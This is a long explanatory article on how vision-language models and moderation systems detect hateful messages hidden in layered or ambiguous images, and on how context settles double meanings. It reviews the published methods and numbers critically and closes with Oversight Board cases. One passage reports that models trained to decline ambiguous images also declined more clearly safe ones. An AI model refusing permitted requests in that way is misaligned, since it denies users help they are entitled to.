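| GLM-4.5V | 4.9 | 43.8 | 69.8 | 95.3 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.3 | 22.3 | 50.2 | 89.1 | 47.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 8.2 | 41.9 | 87.5 | 43.0 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 5.2% to 56.6% with SMSP. The model's results for the single filter may contain a copying error, because its three scores on small characters are identical to those for a different method.

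SMSP beat the fixed filter on every model and did not reduce accuracy on plain characters. But the models still missed many hidden characters that people read almost perfectly, and the two best-known commercial systems in the table gained less than an open model with 8 billion parameters.

Tests of Qwen3-VL-8B with one copy at a time show why several are needed. With the smallest copy and the original, it read 76% of the large characters but 47% of the small ones. With the largest copy, it read 15% of the large and 88% of the small. With all three copies, it read 77% of the large and 92% of the small.

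Keeping the original image matters just as much. Tu and colleagues ran the same model on three standard sets of questions about ordinary images. On one, SimpleVQA, it scored 47.5% normally and 46.5% with SMSP, but 9.5% when the blur-and-contrast filter replaced the image and 5.0% with SMSP's copies alone. A platform that replaced every upload with a filtered version before moderating it would lose much of its model's ability to interpret ordinary pictures.

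Tu and colleagues also tried the methods on images that hide harmful patterns. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy was 4.3% on the untreated images, 63.5% with blur and contrast, and 71.0% with SMSP. SMSP's advantage over a single filter was smaller than for characters, probably because recognising a symbol requires less fine detail than telling a 6 from an 8. Tu and colleagues did not report a false-alarm rate for this test, and neither did Qu and colleagues for theirs.

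The extra images increase token use and running time. Tu and colleagues report 2,949 input tokens and 1.43 seconds per question with three copies, compared with 1,023 tokens and 1.08 seconds without SMSP. But 2,949 tokens cover only three images at this resolution, and the method as described sends four, which would take about 3,900. They report 3,912 tokens and 1.77 seconds for the next higher setting, so the true slowdown may be closer to 60% than to the 30% they state.

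### Retraining the encoder

A platform can also retrain the encoder to detect hidden shapes. Qu and colleagues' retrained probe reached 82% accuracy, but their best result came from prompt learning, which replaces the probe with two trainable vectors, one standing in for a caption meaning "hateful" and the other for a caption meaning "harmless". The program assigns each image to the closer vector. With CLIP frozen, this method reached 63.7% accuracy and found only 42% of the hateful images. Retraining the whole encoder as well raised accuracy to 93.8% and recall to 94.7%. Since half the images were harmless, this implies a specificity of about 93%.

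This is a much better test than one on hateful images alone, and the harmless half included objects such as apples and chairs as well as digits. But roughly 3,000 images is a small set for retraining an encoder, and Qu and colleagues warn that a classifier trained on so few could overfit, learning the particular images instead of the general pattern. The hateful half contained only 62 messages, so if the images were split at random, most of the hateful test images would show a message that also appeared in training in another scene. The 93.8% would then measure how well the classifier recognises known messages, and would give a platform little evidence of how well it recognises new ones.

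Retraining also changes which filters help. Chen and Soydaner cite results for a CLIP model that another team had retrained on IllusoryVQA, a collection of scenes that each hide a digit, an item of clothing or an animal. Adding a fixed blur lowered its accuracy on the animal images from 94.4% to 88.7%. Apparently, blurring can do more harm than good once an encoder has learned to find the shape in the original picture.

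### Matching against a library

Chen and Soydaner treat detection partly as a search problem. Their five-step method, Adaptive View Retrieval (July 2026), compares each image with a library of templates, which are plain pictures of known slurs, symbols and digits.

1. **Make seven views.** They are the original, a version with higher contrast, a version that shows edges with the small gaps closed, a low-pass version (heavily blurred) and three versions based on separating a foreground from its background. Those three are a black-and-white mask of the foreground, the same mask inverted, and the foreground in its original colours on a neutral background.
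2. **Encode them.** A frozen CLIP encoder turns each view into a vector, and a small trained network for each kind of view adjusts it. The program does the same to seven views of every template.
3. **Weight the views.** Another small network, the gate, takes the vectors of the image's seven views and gives each view a weight. The weights add up to 1 and differ from image to image.
4. **Find the best match.** The program compares each view of the image with the same view of each template and adds up the weighted similarities. The template with the highest total wins.
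5. **Decide whether the image is harmful.** A separate network takes the weighted average of the image's own vectors and returns a verdict.

The score in the fourth step, for template j, is

Sⱼ = τ · (α₁c₁ⱼ + α₂c₂ⱼ + … + α₇c₇ⱼ)

Here αₖ is the weight of view k, and cₖⱼ is the similarity between view k of the image and view k of the template. The similarity is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. The system learns the scaling factor τ in training, and τ doesn't affect which template scores highest.

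Here is an invented example with three views, two templates and τ = 10. The image hides the letter "L".

| View | Weight | Similarity to "L" | Similarity to "7" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Mask | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Low-pass | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.45 |

- Score for "L": 10 × (0.2 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 6.1
- Score for "7": 10 × (0.2 × 0.32 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.45) ≈ 4.1

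The original view alone would have given "7" by a small margin. The low-pass view corrects this because it has half the weight and matches "L" much better.

In Chen and Soydaner's trained system, the gate gave most of the weight to the low-pass view when the hidden content was a slur. For clearly visible symbols, it divided the weight more evenly between the low-pass and foreground views, and for fainter symbols it shifted weight towards the low-pass view. A moderator reviewing a decision can inspect these weights and the selected template.

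Chen and Soydaner present the library as a way to respond to new threats without retraining the system. Adding a new symbol to the library can let the system identify it, but the system may still call the image harmless because the verdict in the fifth step doesn't depend on which template matched best. A platform could fix this with a rule that blocks any image whose best match is on a list of hateful templates. Chen and Soydaner report a "category match" rate of 89.3%. If, as the name suggests, this is how often the best match was of the right type, the rule would work fairly well, although nobody has measured its false alarms.

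### What the 93% rests on

Averaged over three training runs, Adaptive View Retrieval reached a balanced accuracy of 93.2%, with a recall of 95.9% and a specificity of 90.6%. Chen and Soydaner then removed parts of the system or held them fixed to find out which ones mattered.

| Version | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full system | 93.2 |
| Seven views with equal weights | 89.1 |
| Seven views, with all the weight on the original | 82.6 |
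| Original view only | 79.5 |
| Trained only to match templates | 47.8 |

Training accounts for a lot of the improvement. A system trained on the original view alone scores about 60%, far better than the best untrained filter. Adding the other six views raises the score by roughly ten points, even when all views have equal weight. The gate adds four more, but its contribution is less certain because results varied by about three points from run to run. The dramatic result in the last row is not very informative, because the verdict network in that version received no training on harmful and harmless images and was bound to perform at about chance.

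Chen and Soydaner count 58 errors in 1,170 test images, 41 of them missed hateful images and 17 false alarms on digits. They say they set aside 15% of the messages for testing, but the 62 hateful messages and ten digits, each in 30 scenes, make 2,160 images, and 15% of those is only 324.

The numbers are consistent if 1,170 is the total for all three runs. Each run would then have 390 test images, or 13 messages in 30 scenes each. The error counts also fit this total. At a recall of 95.9%, 41 misses imply about 990 hateful images, and at a specificity of 90.6%, 17 false alarms imply about 180 harmless ones. With 30 scenes per message, that is 11 hateful messages and two harmless digits per run.

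The specificity of 90.6% seems to depend on two hidden digits at a time. Specificity also ranged from 84.4% to 91.1% as Chen and Soydaner varied the training settings.

The recall figure of 95.9%, on the other hand, may be too low. On images whose message people could make out, the system caught 99.4% of the text and 96.4% of the symbols, both above 95.9%. The main test therefore probably included images that Qu and colleagues had discarded because their annotators couldn't make out the message. Missing some of those would do little harm.

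A bigger problem is that all the harmless images hid digits. Chen and Soydaner call these "look-alikes", but most digits look nothing like a hate symbol. Harder cases would include a religious emblem that shares its shape with an extremist one, a geometric company logo, or an innocent word one letter away from a slur. A network trained with only digits as harmless examples might learn to recognise digits and flag everything else. The test also had no ordinary photographs, which make up nearly all of what a platform receives.

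The test of new messages is also limited. Chen and Soydaner kept the test messages out of the training data, but the search can only return messages in the library. Qu and colleagues' 39 pictures of symbols show only 18 different symbols, so a split by message could put one drawing of a symbol in the training set and another in the test set. Chen and Soydaner acknowledge that performance falls when they hold out whole families of symbols, and that their system is unsuited to discovering unknown hateful text.

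Most of the missed images hid faint symbols. Chen and Soydaner describe one in which the low-pass view showed the symbol's rough layout and received the most weight, but separating the foreground from the background produced only noise. The system matched the image to a digit and classified it as harmless. Textured clothing, snow and cluttered backgrounds caused similar problems.

The method works well when the list of possibilities is short and complete. Chen and Soydaner retrained CLIP along with the rest of the system on IllusoryVQA, whose three parts have ten possible answers each. The retrained system identified 96.0% of the digits, 85.5% of the clothing and 97.6% of the animals. People scored 96.7%, 74.6% and 93.0%.

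### Choosing one tool for each image

Low-pass filtering suits street scenes with words in the clothing, but people also hide text in other ways, such as behind stripes or in a nearly transparent layer. Illusion-Guard, a system from the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, first identifies the kind of concealment and then applies one tool designed for it. Thoughtworks' *Seeing beyond the pixels* describes six kinds:

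| Concealment | Tool |
|---|---|
| Text in the coarse brightness of a scene | Shrink, blur and raise the contrast |
| Text in the coarse half of a hybrid image | Make one blurred and one sharpened copy |
| Text in a semi-transparent layer | Place the image on white, then on black |
| Text broken up by stripes | Find the frequency of the stripes and delete it |
| Text squashed in one direction | Stretch the image back along that direction |
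| Text with only partial outlines | Remove speckle and sharpen the edges |

A specialised view, such as the stripe tool, can be better than a blur. Regular stripes repeat at one spatial frequency, so they appear as a sharp spike when the program converts the image to frequencies. Deleting the spike removes the stripes and leaves almost everything else unchanged, whereas a blur strong enough to remove them could also remove thin letters.

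A simple classifier on top of a VLM's vision encoder chooses the tool. The classifier only has to recognise the hiding technique, such as stripes, so it can use an encoder that misses the hidden message itself. After the tool changes the image, a VLM receives instructions suited to that technique, describes the letters and states what they spell.

Thoughtworks tested the system on its own collection of more than 9,000 safe and unsafe images of all six kinds. Thoughtworks reports an average accuracy of 91.46% in one place and 89.72% in another. The second figure is the average of the six separate results, so it is safer to use. Four VLMs that Thoughtworks retrained on the same data averaged between 63% and 75%.

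The better choice between this kind of preprocessing and retraining seems to depend on how the reading is hidden. Illusion-Guard scored 92% on text in the coarse brightness of a scene, as in the layered image that hides "OBEY", while the retrained models scored 38% to 58%. But a retrained Qwen2-VL-7B beat Illusion-Guard on stripes, 98% to 90%, and on partial outlines, 93% to 75%. The comparison therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Thoughtworks's claim that retraining can't replace this kind of preprocessing.

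Illusion-Guard's classifier has no category for an image that hides nothing, so it assigns an ordinary photograph to one of the six techniques, and the tool then alters it. The published results cover only images made with these techniques, so they don't show how often the system would mistakenly find text in such a photograph. Thoughtworks also warns that the tools may fail on unfamiliar or mixed techniques, and that the system judges harm mainly from keywords, without considering context or intent. The published results come from the company's own account of its product and, unlike the tests on Qu and colleagues' images, use a dataset the company built.

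### The false-alarm cost of many views

Illusion-Guard selects one tool for each image. Chen and Soydaner instead questioned a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, about seven views of each HC-Bench image and counted a success if any answer was right. The model scored 17.0% on the original images and 98.2% across the seven views. It scored only 2.7% on images shrunk to 64 pixels, as in SemVink.

Chen and Soydaner conclude that extreme shrinking leaves too little information for a small model, which is plausible but may not be the whole explanation. On untouched images, their 2-billion-parameter model did several times better overall than the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions did in Li and colleagues' test, where neither found more than 5.4% of the words or the objects, even with hints. Smaller versions of a model seldom outperform larger ones by that much, so the two teams probably asked the questions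 or scored the answers differently.

More importantly, counting a hit in any view gives the model seven chances to be right. On HC-Bench this can only help, because every image hides something. In moderation, it also gives the model seven chances to raise a false alarm. If each view wrongly flags a harmless image 2% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one view flags it is

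1 − 0.98⁷ ≈ 13%

If errors were independent across views, the number flagged out of a million harmless images would rise from 20,000 to about 132,000. Real errors are not independent, because the views come from the same picture and usually go to the same model. If the same images were wrongly flagged in every view, the rate would stay at 2%, and it can't exceed 14% however the errors overlap. A platform would have to measure its own system's rate. Even a rate at the low end of that range matters, because harmless images vastly outnumber hateful layered ones.

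One remedy is a stricter threshold for each view. To keep the overall false-positive rate at 2% with seven independent views, each view could wrongly flag only about 0.3% of harmless images, and a threshold that strict would also miss more of the hidden messages.

Another option is to block an image only if two views agree. With the same independent 2% errors, that lowers the false-alarm rate to about 0.8%. But this rule would miss messages that are legible in only one view, which are the reason for using several views. In Tu and colleagues' test, the copy that was best for large characters was the worst for small ones.

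Adaptive View Retrieval combines the views into one score with one threshold, and SMSP gives the model all the copies and asks for one answer, so neither method counts each view separately. Both can still raise false alarms, but each has a single error rate that a platform can measure directly. For SMSP, that measurement has not yet included images that hide nothing and a question about harmful content.

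### Views for bistable images

Rotating a duck-rabbit is a more promising way to recover its hidden reading than blurring it. Rotation reversed the answer for most of the generated duck-rabbits in Takatsuki and colleagues' tests, whereas blurring doesn't separate the duck from the rabbit, because the same lines make both. For this kind of image, it would therefore be reasonable to use several rotated copies and ask directly about the reading that matters with each one.

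A different method might work for figure-ground images. Two of the views in Adaptive View Retrieval are a mask of the foreground and the same mask inverted. For Rubin's vase, inverting the mask would turn a white vase on black into two white faces. Chen and Soydaner use these views to find hidden shapes in scenes, and tests on vase-type drawings would show whether the views also make a model report the faces.

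Rotation also increases false alarms. A harmless photograph can resemble something else when turned, and each extra angle is another chance for a filter to misread it. The 13% calculation applies to seven rotations as well as to seven filters, with the same uncertainty about how much the errors overlap.

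## Measuring whether an image has more than one reading

Giving a model several copies of every upload takes computing time and increases false alarms, so a platform would want to know which images need the extra copies. Classifiers already produce a score that looks useful for this. Shieldstral's score s, for example, is close to 0 or 1 when one verdict has nearly all the probability, and close to 0.5 when "yes" and "no" are about equally likely. A platform could treat images that score near 0.5 as ambiguous and use extra copies only for those.

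That rule would miss any image whose second reading the model did not detect. If the encoder captures the pedestrians in the "OBEY" scene but almost nothing of the word, a classifier that checks for slogans will give the scene the same low score as an ordinary street photograph. Similarly, according to *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), language models had lower uncertainty scores on ambiguous questions than on questions they answered wrongly, because they had committed to one interpretation. A score near 0.5 is also hard to interpret, since the picture may have two strong readings or be too dark to make out.

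### Semantic entropy

Another approach is to ask a model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Comparing the exact text doesn't work, because "a duck" and "it's a duck" differ as text but mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compared meanings instead:

1. Sample ten answers to the same question, with some randomness in the choice of words.
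2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A language model or a specialised entailment model makes this judgement.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, which measures how evenly the answers are spread over them.

SE = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the share of answers in the first group, p₂ the share in the second, and so on. Suppose a model looks at a duck-rabbit, and seven of its ten answers are "duck" in various wordings while three are "rabbit". Then

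SE = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) ≈ 0.61

Ten matching answers would give an entropy of 0, and an even split between two groups would give 0.69. If all ten answers were worded differently, a program that compared only the text would get 2.30, even if they all meant the same thing.

Farquhar and colleagues used semantic entropy to predict which answers from language models were wrong. They measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Over 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a version that ignored meaning. They designed it for answers that change arbitrarily between attempts, and they note that it doesn't help when a model makes the same mistake every time.

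### Why the score runs low on images

Repeated samples come from the same encoding of the picture, so if the model assigns "duck" a probability of 99%, ten samples will all be "duck" about 90% of the time.

In *Visual Semantic Entropy*, Huy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested semantic entropy as an uncertainty score on questions from VILP, a benchmark in which the language suggests one answer and the picture shows another. They kept the questions that Qwen2.5-VL got wrong, for which a useful uncertainty score should be high. They applied the logit lens to the image tokens in the last layer and measured how widely the probability was spread over different words. Semantic entropy was high for the images with the widest spread but low for those with the narrowest, although the model was wrong about both.

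Adding slight noise to the pixels raised semantic entropy for the narrow-spread images by an average of 0.16. This is a modest change, about what would result if one answer in ten differed from the others for half of the images. In three other combinations of model and benchmark, the rise was 0.08 to 0.09, and one of these increases was not statistically significant.

### Visual Semantic Entropy

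Huy and colleagues turned this observation into a score, Visual Semantic Entropy (VSE), in June 2026. The program makes ten copies of the image, each with different noise, and samples one answer to the same question about each copy. It groups the answers by meaning and picks the most typical answer in each group as its representative. The score is

VSE = Σ wₖ wⱼ d(pₖ, pⱼ), summed over all pairs of different groups

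Here wₖ is the share of answers in group k, pₖ is that group's representative, and d is the distance in meaning between two representatives. The sum counts each pair twice, once in each order. If the distance between "duck" and "rabbit" were 0.9, the seven-to-three split would give 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.9 ≈ 0.38. If the three minority answers were "goose" instead, at a distance of 0.3 from "duck", the score would be 0.13. Semantic entropy is 0.61 in both cases because it does not depend on the distance between groups.

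The distance between two answers comes from a general language model, so it can be small even when the difference matters for moderation. For example, "a man with a prop gun" and "a man with a gun" are close in meaning, but a policy may allow one and block the other. A platform could instead set the distance to 1 whenever its policy would treat two answers differently.

VSE deliberately leaves the question unchanged. An earlier method, VL-Uncertainty, rewords the question as well as altering the image. When Huy and colleagues combined rewordings with noisy copies of the image, the groups of answers matched the rewordings more closely than the noisy copies. For Qwen2.5-VL, the most common rewording in a group supplied an average of 54% of its answers, and the most common noisy copy supplied 39%. Much of the variation therefore came from the phrasing of the question.

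Huy and colleagues tested VSE on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma 3 4B, InternVL3.5-8B and LLaVA-NeXT-8B. They used five benchmarks: A-OKVQA and OK-VQA, which require outside knowledge; MM-Vet, which tests a mix of skills; VILP; and VLMs Are Biased, which includes the four-stripe Adidas logo. They ran all five models on A-OKVQA, but only two on every benchmark. The table gives the AUC for those two models.

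| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL, semantic entropy | Qwen2.5-VL, VSE | Gemma 3, semantic entropy | Gemma 3, VSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA | 0.702 | 0.783 | 0.732 | 0.778 |
| OK-VQA | 0.758 | 0.767 | 0.703 | 0.715 |
| MM-Vet | 0.716 | 0.781 | 0.722 | 0.778 |
| VILP | 0.535 | 0.650 | 0.660 | 0.665 |
| VLMs Are Biased | 0.728 | 0.826 | 0.700 | 0.776 |

VSE also beat the other alternatives, including VL-Uncertainty and asking the model to state its confidence, though its lead over the best of them was often small. On A-OKVQA with Qwen2.5-VL, for example, Kernel Language Entropy reached an AUC of 0.774. Most of VSE's improvement over semantic entropy came from the noisy copies. Adding them to ordinary semantic entropy raised its AUC on that test from 0.702 to 0.761, and VSE's grouping and weighting accounted for the rest of the improvement.

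These scores measure how well VSE predicts wrong answers to questions that have a correct answer. None of the benchmarks labels images as having one reading or two, so the results don't show that VSE can tell the two kinds apart. It is also unclear how much of the signal comes from ambiguity rather than general instability under noise. To check this, Huy and colleagues added noise only to the objects a question was about, which gave an AUC of 0.791 for predicting errors. Noise only in the rest of the image gave 0.752, which was still better than semantic entropy without any noise.

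### Three test images

Huy and colleagues did not report on the duck-rabbit or on layered images, but other experiments suggest what the score would do.

The measure would probably stay low for the duck-rabbit. Changes in colour and resolution barely shift a model's preference for the duck, so noise is unlikely to shift it either. Tilting each copy by a few degrees would probably work better, as the rotation tests by Takatsuki and colleagues suggest. Huy and colleagues tried copies with small rotations, shifts and distortions, but on A-OKVQA these predicted Qwen2.5-VL's errors less well than noise did (0.759 against 0.783). A platform that tuned its copies on ordinary photographs would therefore tend to choose variations that don't suit the duck-rabbit.

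Semantic entropy also depends on how the question is worded. For the same Necker cube drawing in Agate's captioning tests, semantic entropy on the cube's orientation would be 0 with the neutral question and near 0.69 with the forced choice.

Noise adds fine detail to a faint layered image, and fine detail already distracts models from a hidden shape. A model would probably describe all ten noisy copies of the street scene as "a busy street at night", for a score of 0. If the copies were instead shrunk to remove the fine detail, the model might describe six as plain street scenes and mention the word in the other four, for a score well above 0. If no variation leads the model to mention the word, the score stays low however obvious the word is to people, so a low score shows only that the variations produced no other answer.

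Grouping the answers also hides the difference between layered and bistable images. "A street whose clothes spell OBEY" implies "a street", but not the other way round, so the two answers land in different groups, just as "duck" and "rabbit" do. A program could record the direction of the implication, but none of these scores uses it. Two answers can both be true of the picture if one implies the other, whereas answers that contradict each other are competing readings.

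A blurry photograph may score higher than either of the other two images, even though it has no good reading. *VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested uncertainty scores on photographs and questions from blind people. It compared clear cases with poor photographs, with vague questions, and with cases in which the question didn't fit the picture well, mostly because it could refer to several things. Semantic entropy separated all three from the clear cases, with AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.80 respectively for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A high score could therefore have any of these causes, and the paper did not test whether a score can identify which. With some models, the length of the answer worked better than semantic entropy. For Gemma 4 12B, answer length reached an AUC of 0.87 on poor photographs, compared with 0.77 for semantic entropy, probably because the model declined to answer 71%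 of the questions about them.

However, poor evidence doesn't always raise the score. In *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, Fauzan and Surya (2026) added simulated fog to 1,000 photographs and asked five small VLMs to identify a marked object from four options. With visibility at about two metres, accuracy was no better than guessing. Yet four of the models gave their chosen option an average probability of 0.68 to 0.84, so most repeated samples would agree. When the options included "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", the models began to choose it at about the point where their accuracy collapsed, or slightly before. One model began later when the option was a plain "I don't know".

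An explicit option of this kind could help separate unclear images from images with two good readings. More detail would settle what a blurry photograph shows, but not whether the duck-rabbit is a duck or a rabbit. A system could first check whether the image is too unclear to judge. If it isn't, the system could use a separate yes-or-no question for each possible reading and treat the image as ambiguous if more than one answer is yes.

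Researchers who study text have a similar problem. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes how common uncertainty scores mix ambiguity in the question with gaps in a model's knowledge, so the scores are worse at predicting errors on ambiguous questions. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) proposes measuring ambiguity from a list of plausible interpretations instead of from answers. With images, this would depend on the model listing the second reading, which the LLaVA models seldom did for the duck-rabbit.

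### Responding to ambiguity

A system that finds two good readings can name both, ask for context or pass the image to a person. A chat assistant can ask its user, but a program that screens uploads may have nobody to ask except the person who posted the image. If the image is blurry, asking for a better copy is more useful than asking for context.

Models rarely list possible readings or ask for clarification unprompted. *AQUA* (Jang and Kim, 2026) sorts questions about photographs into four levels of ambiguity. Models should answer directly when the question is clear, use the scene to answer when it shows what a vague "this" refers to, list the possibilities when there are two or three, and ask for clarification when there are many. GPT-5 chose the intended response for only 23% of the questions, and for less than 1% of those that called for a list or a request for clarification. Explaining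 the four strategies in the prompt raised its overall score to 42%.

Jang and Kim then trained two small models, first on example responses and then with reinforcement learning. A response earned 1 point for the right strategy, 0.7 if it also contained a factual error, and 0 for the wrong strategy. Qwen2.5-VL-3B rose from 33% to 86%, and InternVL3-2B from 26% to 79%, with slightly fewer factual errors than before. But in a check of 200 questions, the majority human judgment matched the intended strategy on only 64% of those that called for a list or a clarification. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored more than 80% on both kinds, so it had partly learned this dataset's conventions about when to list and when to ask.

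The ambiguity in AQUA is in what the question refers to. "What is this player doing?" is unclear if two players are in view, but each player is easy to see. A duck-rabbit image shows one object that can be seen as either of two animals, and a moderation program applies the same question to every image. Whether the training would carry over to these cases is untested.

In *AmbiSteer*, Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) steered the vectors inside the language model to make it ask for clarification or list alternatives, without retraining. Steering alone did little, but combined with an instruction it raised the share of ambiguous questions on which Qwen3-VL asked for clarification to 92%, from 44% with the instruction alone. The steered models also asked for clarification or listed alternatives when the question was clear, so the researchers trained a linear classifier to predict from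 a model's internal vectors whether a question was ambiguous, and reversed the steering when it predicted the question was clear. Across three models, the share of questions handled appropriately rose from 59% to 77%. The classifier was right for 94% of the AQUA questions, but only 77% of those from ClearVQA, the dataset behind *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask* (2025). A similar classifier might detect ambiguous images without any sampling, but it would need labelled examples.

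Reddy and colleagues trained models to decline when a photograph could show something safe or dangerous, such as unmarked capsules, and to explain what can't be determined from the picture. Their scoring model scores the description of the image separately from the confidence of the conclusion, so an accurate description can't make up for an unjustified conclusion. After this training, Qwen 3.5 2B declined on 91% of ambiguous images, up from 22%, and on 4.8% of clearly safe ones, up from 0.3%. A version trained only on scores for the final response did worse on both, at 73% and 11.7%. The gain was much smaller under the other grading instructions, from 49% to 62%, and Gemma 4 E4B still helped with 61% of the ambiguous images after training.

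The ambiguous training images included low-quality or obscured photos as well as clear pictures of objects whose identity was uncertain. The model trained on them can decline for either reason, so a reviewer would have to read its explanation to know whether a better photo would help.

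## How context and audience settle a double meaning

With many images, as with the photograph of unmarked capsules, only something outside the picture can settle which reading matters. This might be a caption, the history of a symbol or the audience.

### Differences between viewers

People differ in which animal they see first in the duck-rabbit drawing. In *Do ambiguous images provide psychological insights?*, Wiseman and Watt (2025) showed it to 300 people online, of whom 213 reported seeing the duck first and 85 the rabbit. They were testing popular claims that what people see first reveals something about their character, for example that those who see the rabbit first tend to procrastinate.

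Wiseman and Watt's tests did not support most of these claims. They compared the readings of four drawings with 16 measures of personality, thinking style and age. Ten of the 64 comparisons were statistically significant, when about three would be expected by chance. But the strongest correlation was only 0.17, and none of the ten would survive a standard correction for multiple comparisons. People who saw the duck first did score slightly lower on optimism, as some websites claim (4.20 against 4.65 on a seven-point scale), but Wiseman and Watt doubt that a difference this small affects everyday behaviour.

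The claim about Easter comes from a 1993 experiment at Zurich Zoo. According to IFLScience's *The time of year affects how you see this optical illusion*, researchers showed the duck-rabbit to 265 people at Easter and 276 in October. They questioned visitors only on their way in, so that the animals inside couldn't influence the answers. People tended to see a rabbit at Easter and a duck in October. The effect is plausible, but the experiment compared only two days, so other differences between those days could have contributed.

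The evidence on culture is stronger. *Orientation and Experience in the Perception of Form* (Kihlstrom, Peterson and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of 944 American and 1,099 Australian students on a silhouette that can be seen as a whale or a kangaroo. The researchers told the students that the figure was ambiguous and gave them five minutes to list everything it resembled. Nearly everyone saw the whale or a similar sea animal. The kangaroo, or a similar land animal, appeared on the lists of 54% of the Australians and 31% of the Americans. Rotating the figure mattered about as much as nationality, and at the two best angles almost three quarters of the students found the kangaroo.

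Familiarity had less effect on which animal students saw first. Of the students who found the kangaroo, 12% of the Australians and 5% of the Americans saw it before the whale. That is roughly 6% of all the Australian students tested and 2% of all the Americans.

A much larger difference appears with the Coffer illusion, a pattern that looks like rows of rectangles but also contains 16 circles, as Creative Bloq's *What can you see in this optical illusion?* explains. In *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion*, 97% of American and British participants saw only rectangles or saw them first, while 96% of Himba participants from traditional villages in Namibia saw only circles or saw them first. The researchers suggest that people who grow up among right-angled buildings become more attuned to rectangles. The groups differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate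 the effect of buildings, but it shows that a reading obvious to nearly everyone in one audience can be secondary in another. The researchers note that the images used to train machines also come mostly from built-up environments.

For a safety classifier, these results mean that the share of viewers who see a given reading depends on the audience as well as the image. If the kangaroo were the harmful reading, very different shares of Australian and American viewers would see it in the same image. No study has measured this difference for harmful images, but it could be larger, because the meaning of a political symbol depends on local knowledge that many viewers lack.

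### The rats from Knin

Human decision-makers have to deal with such meanings too. The Oversight Board, an independent body, reviews Meta's moderation of Facebook and Instagram. Its rulings on individual posts bind the company, but its recommendations do not. The disputes in the cases described here are over what rats, runes and monkeys stand for, as with a thumbs-up. Anyone can see them in the images, which aren't bistable or layered.

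The Oversight Board's June 2022 decision *Knin cartoon* concerns an edited version of Disney's *The Pied Piper* on a Croatian Facebook page. A piper lures rats out of a city and into a tractor, and the townspeople live happily ever after. The video never mentions Serbs, but the editor had renamed the city Knin, the capital of a breakaway Serb state until Croatian forces retook it in 1995. That operation reportedly displaced and killed Serb civilians, some of whom fled on tractors. The piper comes from the home village of a singer known for an anti-Serb song. The Board concluded that the rats stood for ethnic Serbs and that the video celebrated their expulsion.

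Before the Board took the case, users had reported the video 397 times and it had more than 380,000 views. Croatian-speaking reviewers had decided about 40 times that it broke no rule. They may well have understood the references. Meta tells its reviewers to apply policies as written and not to evaluate intent, and the Board inferred that the reviewers thought the rule on comparing people to animals covered only explicit comparisons. None of them passed the video to Meta's specialist teams. After enough of these decisions, an automatic system began rejecting new reports without another review.

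Meta first decided that the video violated only the spirit of the policy, then that it violated the letter as well. The Board agreed and recommended that Meta prohibit implicit references whenever people would reasonably understand them, which makes the rule depend on the audience. The Board relied on the place names, the song and the tractor, and then on viewers' comments and reports, which confirmed that people had made the connection.

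A VLM could accurately describe this video as rats climbing into a tractor. A filter that judged only that description would repeat the reviewers' mistake, even though the encoder made no error.

Cartoons can also insinuate something without relying on local history. The cartoon in the Oversight Board's *Media conspiracy cartoon* (2024) implied that Jewish people control the media and equated the Black Lives Matter movement with a monkey. Meta left it up until the Board raised the case.

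### One rune, two outcomes

The Oversight Board's *Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organizations* (2025) covers three Instagram posts, two of which contain the Odal rune, so they allow an unusually close comparison. The Nazis appropriated this letter from an old European alphabet, and white supremacists still use it.

In one post, the rune appears in the caption beside hearts and a rifle drawn with typed characters. The photos show a woman wearing an iron cross with a swastika and a T-shirt with an assault rifle and "Defend Europe", a slogan common among white supremacists. The Board found that each signal alone might not break the rules but that together they glorified white supremacy, and it upheld Meta's decision to remove the post.

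The other post shows drawings of the rune wrapped around a sword, with a quotation about blood and fate from the German nationalist writer Ernst Jünger. Its caption describes the rune's early history, calls it a symbol of heritage, homeland and family, and offers prints for sale. The Board agreed with Meta that the post should stay up, because the caption seemed neutral and a sword alone was not enough to prove a violation. The surrounding material therefore decided both cases, and the rune's history was only a reason to examine them. The post that stayed up had far more views, about 25,000 against 3,000, but this did not affect the result.

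People can disagree about what an image means even when they have more context. The remaining post put the words "Slavic Army" and a Kolovrat, a type of swastika used by neo-Nazis and some neo-pagans, over a woman's face. The caption expressed Slavic pride and a hope that the user's people would "wake up". Most of the Board members on the case saw this as glorifying white nationalism. A minority argued that Slavic pride also has cultural and historical meanings, and that Meta could have stopped recommending the post instead of removing it.

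Meta told the Board that it sorts symbols linked to banned organisations and ideologies into three groups:

| Symbols in the group | Usual treatment | When there is no caption or other context |
|---|---|---|
| A very short list of notorious symbols that banned organisations use heavily | Meta treats the symbol itself as a violation | Meta removes the post, and penalises the account if the symbol is the main focus |
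| A much longer list of symbols that appear mostly in connection with banned organisations or ideologies, including the Kolovrat | Meta treats the symbol as a violation unless the context is an allowed one, such as political discussion | Meta removes the post without a penalty |
| A very short list of symbols that also have common harmless uses, including the Odal rune | Specialists look for context that points to a banned ideology | Meta removes the post without a penalty |

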